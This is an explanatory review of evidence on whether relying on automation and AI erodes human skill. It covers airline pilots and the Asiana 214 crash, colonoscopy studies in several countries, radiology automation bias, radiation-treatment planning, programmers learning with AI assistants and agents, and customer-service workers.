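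The computer normally updates this picture for her, which should give her more time to follow the flight. Many pilots used that time to think about something else. Casner and colleagues asked them roughly every two minutes what was on their minds. With the flight management computer running, 20 percent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5 percent without it. Mind wandering was positively correlated with navigation errors (0.56) and more strongly with repeated stall warnings (0.76).

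Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the computer's work may keep their navigation skills, while those who do not monitor it lose them. This would weaken the premise that automation displaces practice, because careful supervision could be practice too. Research on memory makes the idea plausible. Arthur and colleagues cite evidence that mental rehearsal helps people retain skills, and that it helps more with cognitive skills than with physical ones. An engineer who predicted each beam's load before looking at the AI's figure might keep some of her skill even if the AI did every calculation.

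The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from 16 pilots, and easily distracted people may be worse at navigation whatever their habits. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can easily learn to monitor more actively, because it is hard to pay attention to a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had the same doubt about operators in automated plants.

If engineering is like flying in this respect, the engineer may lose her skills unevenly. After five years of using AI, she might still work through a familiar formula correctly but be slower to notice that the system had left out a load or applied the wrong formula, a loss that a test of her arithmetic would not detect.

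### How often pilots choose to fly by hand

Many airlines let pilots switch off some of the automation on ordinary flights to practise. An opt-in rule gives workers a similar choice, except that pilots start with automation and must decide to do without it.

The pilots in Ebbatson's study had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month but had made an average of only three approaches by hand, with individual totals ranging from none to ten. Two pilots share the flying on each flight, so no pilot could have flown all 25 approaches herself, but most still did not use every opportunity to practise. Weather, routes and time off work affected how much they practised, and Ebbatson thought their attitude to risk probably did too.

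Pilots who did practise often chose an easier version. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues at least sometimes turned off the autopilot while keeping the flight director on, but only two ever turned off both. With the flight director on, pilots move the controls themselves but still follow the computer's instructions. Casner and colleagues concluded that this is probably not enough to maintain pilots' skill at reading the instruments. Workers with an opt-in rule might make a similar compromise, for example by writing the final version of a report themselves after AI has decided what the report should argue.

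These figures are pilots' own estimates, and neither group represents pilots in general. Still, they suggest that knowing about skill fade is not enough to make people practise. When Ebbatson asked pilots whether flying automated aircraft had affected their hand-flying, 77 percent said their skills had deteriorated.

Several experienced pilots whom Ebbatson interviewed called hand-flying a "catch 22". If they turned the automation off, their workload rose and they might let the aircraft drift outside permitted limits, but if they left it on, their skills would fade. Pilots who practise take on the extra work and risk immediately, in front of a colleague and with passengers on board, while the benefit comes later, if at all, because they may never need the skill in an emergency.

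An accident at East Midlands Airport in England shows that this concern is reasonable. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather, with the flight director on. They had not selected the right mode, so it gave no descent guidance, and the aircraft was slightly too high. They turned the flight director off and continued using raw instrument data. The aircraft swung from side to side and lost too much speed, and its tail struck the runway. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and concluded that the pilot's poor manual flying had contributed to the accident. He needed more practice, but practising on a passenger flight was risky.

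### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

An employer that lets pilots fly by hand can still influence how much they practise. On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of its 291 passengers died, and 49 passengers and crew suffered serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, examined the airline's automation policy as well as the crew's actions.

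The weather was clear, and the crew were making a visual approach, guided mainly by their view of the runway. The pilot at the controls was training to be a 777 captain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had never attempted such an approach in a 777 without a radio beam to guide his descent, except in a simulator, and he felt stressed about it.

According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was too high, and the pilot tried to bring it down faster by selecting a different autopilot mode, which made it start to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this also stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the speed.

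The aircraft then descended too steeply and kept slowing down. The crew realised at about 200 feet that it was too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, which was too late.

Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and "did not encourage manual flight" on passenger services. The NTSB concluded that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more during training, he would most likely have recognised that the aircraft was losing speed and added power. Holding a steady speed was also the skill most closely related to recent practice in Ebbatson's study. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to Asiana's chief executive, the NTSB asked the airline to change its policy so that pilots flew by hand more often in training and on ordinary flights.

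The automation policy only partly explains the accident. The NTSB did not include it in its formal statement of probable cause and contributing factors, but did include the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches. It also cited tiredness, poor supervision by the instructor and the complexity of the automatic systems. The pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and throttle worked together, and more hand-flying would not necessarily have corrected that. He needed to be able to fly without the automation and to understand what it was doing when it was only partly in control.

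An opt-in rule might not have helped him much. It would have stopped Asiana from ordering him to use automation, but not from recommending it, and it would not have added any hand-flying to his training. A pilot who has seldom flown without automation may reasonably choose to use it on a busy approach to a major airport, even when he is free to refuse it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

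Cockpit automation is narrower and more predictable than most AI that people use at work. An autopilot controls a few measurable things, such as height and direction, and the pilot can check the result against her instruments. Someone who reviews an AI-written legal argument may have no similarly independent way to check it. AI systems may also make mistakes more often than autopilots, which could help supervisors stay alert and give them more practice at finding errors. We cannot tell from the pilot studies whether that practice would make up for supervisors doing less of the work themselves.

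Pilots must also pass regular tests to keep their licences, while few office workers have to show their employer what they can do without software. Skill fade could therefore go further in an office before anyone noticed it. Ebbatson's results may understate the problem even for pilots, because he tested them straight after their annual licence check, when all of them had just practised and passed.

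Performance in a simulator is an imperfect guide to the risk of an accident. Pilots tend to fly better in a test than in a real emergency, so the studies may overestimate how well they would handle one. But a small deviation from the ideal path usually harms nobody, and pilots seldom have to fly without any automation. Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014) reports that Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the Asiana crew had relied too heavily on automation, but also that "automation has made aviation safer". An airline could thus have less skilled pilots and fewer accidents at the same time, although its passengers would be at greater risk if the automation failed.

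These pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation. All 16 in the study by Casner and colleagues had practised flying on raw data extensively during their early training. The researchers warn that their finding about how well hand-flying skill lasts may not apply to future pilots if airlines and flight schools teach less hand flying. A young engineer who has used AI since her first week at work may have much less skill to retain.

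## Doctors' unaided performance after AI assistance

The pilot studies mostly compared people who had practised more with people who had practised less. A more direct test of whether AI use weakens skill would measure the same workers' unaided performance before and after they started using AI. Researchers have come closest to this in colonoscopy, because clinics record what doctors find and know when they introduced AI.

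In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining as she withdraws the camera. She looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video as she works and mark anything that looks like a polyp. She decides whether each mark is right and must also find any polyps the system misses.

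The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, so a fall in the rate could harm patients.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The equipment then automatically turned the AI on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

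Nineteen doctors performed the 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. Each had already done more than 2,000, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

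Healthcare in Europe (2025) quoted a comment in the same journal that called this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. The rate fell at all four centres. Most of the doctors did worse than before, although four did better.

The rate fell much more among the five women doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, than among the 14 men, from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The men's change was small enough to be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after the AI arrived would have been about 26 percent. Budzyń and colleagues call for more research on this difference. They also found that the centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which might be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

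### Other explanations for the fall

The larger trial used the date of each examination to decide whether a patient's doctor had AI. This lets researchers compare days with and without AI in the same period, but it doesn't help them compare the months before AI arrived with the months after. A randomised test of skill would assign doctors rather than patients. Half would use AI for several months and half would work without it, then all would take the same test with the AI off. In Poland, all 19 doctors started using AI within a few weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered their detection rate.

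Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Among patients examined without AI, the later ones were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the extra men should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. Younger patients, however, are less likely to have them. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients.

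Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, suspects in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the patients remained. She notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to AI-free examinations. She also criticises the lack of withdrawal times, which record how long a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurries is likely to find fewer adenomas. These doctors had many more patients in the later period, and without withdrawal times we cannot tell whether they had lost skill or were working faster.

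Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, lower than their own rate without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the AI helped these doctors at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain part of the fall in detection without AI.

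Budzyń and colleagues propose a different explanation, that doctors in earlier trials who used AI for some patients may have become worse at examining the others without it. If so, the trials would have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with unusually poor unaided work. Zhou finds this explanation hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise a further objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. They consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, although the study was too small to rule out chance. This drop of about a fifth is proportionally similar to the drop in the detection rate.

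The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards, so any decline may have been mostly in finding less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the results are also consistent with a rise or fall of nearly half.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged many of these weaknesses in the original paper. They argued that the performance of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But the doctors' experience is also a reason to doubt that a few months of part-time AI use could make them much worse. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions, and called for rigorous trials to find out whether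 the effect was real.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Procedural skills usually take many months to fade, even when people largely stop practising. The Polish doctors had used AI for only about three months, and they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it.

A change in working habits could happen faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes moved less around the colonoscopy image when they had AI to help detect polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the system's marks might keep scanning less of the image when working without it.

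In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on getting a complete view of the bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

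If a supervisor's habits have changed, she might recover soon after she stops using the AI, or as soon as someone reminds her to search the whole image, but if her skill has faded, she will need to practise. In either case she would miss more adenomas on the day the AI failed. If the Polish result is real, some unaided practice may not be enough to prevent this, because these doctors had regular AI-free days and their detection rate still fell.

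### Studies that found no decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023, and found no such fall. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients from each group so that the groups were similar.

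A running total of the doctors' results showed whether their detection was improving or getting worse over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the AI was introduced got better at finding them without AI as the study went on. Those who had started below 25 percent showed no significant change in their unaided work.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, describes it as the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill these doctors. It also notes that the study covered only one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Every doctor in the study also had access to AI. Doctors can improve a great deal in three years, so those at this centre might have improved even more without it. The study makes a large loss of skill unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one that ordinary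 learning concealed.

The detection rate may also fail to reflect what matters most to patients. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese results, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that AI might distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

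Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation than doctors missing such large growths. This is plausible, but it weakens their study, since such differences could have affected its other results.

The best test so far of whether a decline lasts comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers had expected AI to help the doctors find more polyps, and the improvement to last after the doctors stopped using it.

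They counted colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. The Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable as a result, but the changes within each row of the table are informative.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
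| Norwegian, over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' performance hardly changed after the AI was removed, with three of the six doing worse and three doing better. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their unaided rate afterward was no better than their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last stage, including one who did only 14.

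Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any decline in their unaided performance might have disappeared by the time it was measured. This would fit a change in habits better than a lasting loss of skill.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI very little. The AI did not improve their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If so, they would have kept practising their own search with the AI on, and we could learn little from the study about doctors who depend on it.

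The Norwegian result is also imprecise. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other. There is only weak evidence either way on whether AI worsens experienced doctors' unaided performance.

The US Veterans Health Administration came close to running a better test when it randomly chose which of its facilities would get AI first. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 facilities with AI and fell slightly, from 51.8 to 51.1 percent, at 97 without it. Switching off the AI for a few weeks and comparing doctors at the two sets of facilities would have shown whether the doctors with AI had become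 worse at working alone, but this was not part of the study. Dominitz and colleagues write that the effect on deskilling "remains undetermined".

Such a comparison will soon be harder to make at the VA, which has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. In a survey of 124 doctors who took part, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80 percent of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so they were getting much less unaided practice than the doctors in Poland. A quarter of those surveyed worried about relying on AI too much.

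The evidence is no better for trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that these endoscopists detect more adenomas when using AI, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

### Automation bias in radiology

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated far fewer images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, although the most experienced were misled least.

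The experiment demonstrates automation bias rather than skill fade. A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI suggestion might have read the same X-ray correctly without it, and she can make this mistake even if she is new to using AI.

The two problems need different remedies. A hospital could reduce automation bias by asking the radiologist to record her own opinion before she sees the AI's answer. If her skill had faded, that opinion might be wrong too, and she would need more practice at reading images without AI. But practice alone might not stop her from deferring to the AI. An opt-in rule cannot fully protect a supervisor from automation bias, since she has to look at the AI's answer to check it.

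People may also inspect images less carefully because they expect AI help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment as evidence of this. The effect doesn't depend on a wrong suggestion or a loss of skill, and it might disappear if people knew that no help was coming.

To measure skill fade in radiology, researchers would have to test radiologists without AI before they started using it and again after months or years of use. Large studies of breast screening in Germany and Sweden instead measured how AI affected cancer detection while it was available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of changes in unaided skill after AI use in only one study, the Polish one. It did not count the Japanese and Norwegian studies, so it may have missed work on radiologists too. Still, the evidence from radiology mainly concerns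 whether experts can resist a wrong answer rather than whether they lose skill through lack of practice.

### Cancer specialists who felt their intuition fading

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of cancer specialists, describes how such a loss might feel to the person experiencing it. The study followed a North American hospital system as it introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. A treatment plan must direct enough radiation at a tumour to control it while sparing the healthy tissue nearby. The software produces a first plan, which specialists then review and adjust.

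The 42 participants included doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans. Ehsan and colleagues held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which people explained their thinking aloud as they worked. After several months, some participants began to worry about their judgement. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan.

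The performance figures had only improved, with planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better. These figures measure how well the specialists and the software work together, so they could keep improving even if the specialists were becoming less able to work alone.

The researchers also observed some changes in behaviour directly. One dosimetrist would normally have made three or four possible plans by hand, but she often stopped after one or two once she had seen the AI's version. She was getting less practice, which supports the claim that AI use can displace it. But this does not show that she had become worse at planning, and no errors resulted.

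The evidence that skills declined comes mostly from what participants said. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists reported that they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. At one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI, and they completed it but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", but they describe the exercise as informal and report neither times nor a matching test from before the software arrived. We cannot tell how much slower these dosimetrists had become, or whether this plan was harder than usual.

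People can overestimate or underestimate their own skills. The pilots in Gillen's study overestimated theirs, so the specialists might have lost more skill than they realised. But many radiation oncologists initially expected AI to sideline or replace them, which could have made them quick to notice signs of decline. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures don't show how many had become worse at their jobs.

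Ehsan and colleagues also changed the software during the study. When participants raised concerns about relying on it, the researchers added a display that showed who had changed a plan, when and why. The later interviews therefore describe work with the modified software, by participants who had spent months discussing the risk of losing skill.

Responses varied. Some experienced specialists ignored the AI's plan in unusual cases, where they trusted their own judgement more. A few participants arranged their own practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another started a weekly bet in which the team predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet kept them thinking about the problem even though the AI still produced the plan.

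These participants were a minority, and Ehsan and colleagues describe the general trend as complacency. When one participant argued that staff needed time to practise planning by hand, a hospital administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

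## Programmers who learn with AI and skill that never forms

Most of the pilots and doctors in these studies already knew how to work unaided, but people who have AI from the start may never learn to. Programming is a good field for studying this, because AI can write working code for people who do not understand it. Programmers also have to keep learning new tools, so even experienced ones are often beginners at part of their job.

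### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. All 52 participants had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so most were beginners only at Trio.

All participants started with a short warm-up exercise without AI. For the main tasks, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

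All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's main concepts, could read code that used Trio and could find bugs. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to check AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code, since people can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or an AI query.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or slightly more than 15 percentage points. This is 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average AI user scored lower than about 77 percent of the people who worked without AI. The gap appeared at every level of coding experience and was largest on the debugging questions.

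Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI became better at debugging because they had more bugs to fix. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio worked, and the quiz tested the same concepts. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not control how many errors each person encountered, so they could not test it directly.

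AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 35-minute limit probably hid some of the benefit, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens.

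### Six ways of using the assistant

The average for the AI group hides large differences. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by what they asked the assistant to do.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 4 | Had AI write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 22 min | 35% |
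| Repeated AI debugging | 4 | Had AI find and fix problems | 31 min | 24% |
| Code first, then questions | 2 | Had AI write code, then asked about it | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanations | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual questions only | 7 | Asked how Trio worked, then wrote and fixed the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as participants without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. These averages don't prove that AI is harmless to learning as long as people ask it for explanations.

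The experiment cannot establish that asking conceptual questions led to higher scores. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence of the effect of access. But the AI users chose what to ask. Those who asked how Trio worked may have been more curious or quicker to learn, and might have scored well however they used the assistant. To test whether the type of use matters, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask only conceptual questions and others to have AI write the code.

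The groups are also very small, and the highest score in the table comes from two people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on how people practise elite skills with AI, notes that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect was concentrated. Anthropic's summary says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

The four people who gradually handed over their work began by asking questions, like the successful learners, but then let AI write the code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the group's low scores largely to not learning the second task's concepts. This suggests that delegation itself interfered with learning, although these people may have delegated because they had already lost interest.

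### Objections to the experiment

Goedecke argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the experiment understates how much time AI saves. Nine AI users retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and four others did both. Excluding the people who retyped code, Goedecke calculates that the AI users were 25 percent faster than the participants without AI.

This is a fair criticism of the speed result, although excluding participants afterwards also undoes the benefit of random assignment. The criticism doesn't explain the quiz scores. Participants who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so retyping seems to have taught them nothing extra.

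Goedecke also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. A newer one might have saved more time. But GPT-4o could write complete solutions to both tasks, so bad code is unlikely to have caused the low quiz scores. A better assistant would probably have given participants even less reason to work out what the code did.

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a harsher critique, argues that the two groups were not comparable. AI users could get help with Python's syntax, while the others worked against the clock in an unfamiliar editor that seemed to lack ordinary aids such as code completion. In the last pilot study, people without AI did struggle with syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60 percent of them finished both tasks. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main study.

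The group without AI scored higher in both the pilot and the main study, even though poor tools and stress would normally make people learn less. But the critique is right that the experiment cannot separate the effect of lacking AI from the effect of lacking other help. If struggling with the code helped this group learn it, programmers with a good ordinary editor might have learned less.

Participants also had little reason to care about Trio. They received a flat $150, and the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. One AI user wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy." Another said the time limit had discouraged the kind of thinking they would normally do. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for years might try harder to understand it, though a deadline at work could have much the same effect as the instruction to hurry.

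The most serious limitation of Shen and Tamkin's study is that it took only about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so the data don't show whether the gap would have lasted. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students immediately and again two days later. The 55 students whose results they analysed wrote three short programs in C, using either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. Those with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89 percent compared with 69 percent, but remembered less about it.

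| Students' recall of the work | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Two days later | 39% | 52% |

The gap did not close over the two days. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a longer study by Barcaui, in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than traditional learners on a surprise test after 45 days. These results make it harder to dismiss Shen and Tamkin's gap as short-lived. But programming takes more than remembering code from an exercise, and neither study followed people long enough to see them become experts.

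Goedecke's best argument is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if AI lets them do more tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI users scored about a quarter lower on the quiz than the other group. If the quiz measures how much people learned, the AI users would need to do about a third more tasks to catch up. They finished only about 8 percent sooner, which is too little time saved to do that many. Even the 25 percent time saving that Goedecke calculates would only just make up the difference.

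The argument works better for Bergh and Vassar's students. Those with ChatGPT averaged 16 minutes on the exercises and the others 24, so they may have learned about as much per minute. But they would have benefited only if they spent the eight minutes they saved learning something else. Goedecke doubts that doing more tasks can fully replace working through code by hand, and suggests that programmers may need separate time to study code.

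### Coding agents

Programmers now often use coding agents, which edit files themselves, instead of asking a chat assistant for help. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning even more, because people can use them with less thought. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested the related question of whether people understand code an agent has written for them.

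Researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and added features to it. Everyone had only the limited chatbot when adding the features.

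Students with the agent built a better game more quickly but understood their code much less. They were not much better at adding features, even though they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code, students with the agent did worse than students without it. Anyone who had to fix such code after the agent failed would have the same difficulty.

The agent showed users every change and asked them to approve it, as a supervisor at work might do. Students who approved the changes file by file answered 78 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, while those who let changes through automatically by sending another request answered 62 percent correctly. But the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored lower than the average student with the chatbot. Reviewing the agent's code was a less effective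 way to understand it than writing code.

Both groups had some AI help, so the study does not compare using an agent with using no AI. It also measured understanding of one program rather than lasting skill. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and newer agents can do far more work before they need a person's help. Students who used the agent knew they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

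### Programmers at work

Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers, who were among the earliest heavy users of coding agents. It surveyed 132 of them in August 2025 and interviewed 53. Respondents said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59 percent of their work on average, up from 28 percent a year earlier. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, so they still spent much of their time checking what Claude did.

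Some engineers worried that they were losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem that Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One worried less about working without AI than about losing the ability to use it safely. Another occasionally did a task by hand even when Claude could have done it, and said, "It helps me keep myself sharp."

The interviews also show how people might fail to acquire skill without noticing. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug without AI reads a lot of irrelevant documents and code, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so an engineer who uses it misses this learning. After years of programming "the hard way", one senior engineer could usually tell what a good answer should look like, but thought more junior engineers would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

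Others disagreed. One said that AI had helped them learn faster by letting them test more ideas. Another admitted that their skills were fading but expected to recover them if needed, which a beginner who had never developed those skills could not do.

These are opinions, not measurements of skill, so we can't tell from them how many people had become worse at programming. The responses were not anonymous, and the people who chose to take part may have had unusually strong views. Because they worked for an AI company, they might have been inclined to praise its product, which makes their worries somewhat more convincing.

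Studies that follow programmers for longer have the same gap. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Most felt they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted somewhat towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". Their questionnaires also asked about skills, but the paper does not report the answers.

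In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers. AI users wrote much more code than other developers but also deleted much more. They may have been deleting code to correct the AI's mistakes, which could be good practice, or just asking it to try again. Logs of how much code people add and delete can't distinguish the two or show what someone could do without AI.

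### Customer-service agents who kept their gains

The strongest evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from customer service. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the 5,172 workers in the study resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour with the AI. New and less skilled workers improved the most.

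The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers see how people performed without it. Workers who had used the AI for only a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before using it. After three months, they were faster even during outages. If they had only been relying on the AI's suggestions, this improvement should have disappeared.

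Workers who followed the AI's suggestions most often at the start improved the most during outages. Those who usually ignored it did not become faster. The researchers suggest that people learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers responded. The AI had learned from earlier conversations, including those of the best workers, so a beginner could pick up some of their methods from it.

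The outage result is less certain than the overall gain in productivity. Outages were rare and did not happen at random. The estimated time saved on each chat was also roughly 15 to 25 percent during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the AI was working. It would be strange if workers benefited more from the AI when they couldn't use it. The researchers acknowledge that chats during outages may have differed from ordinary ones, which could account for some of the apparent learning.

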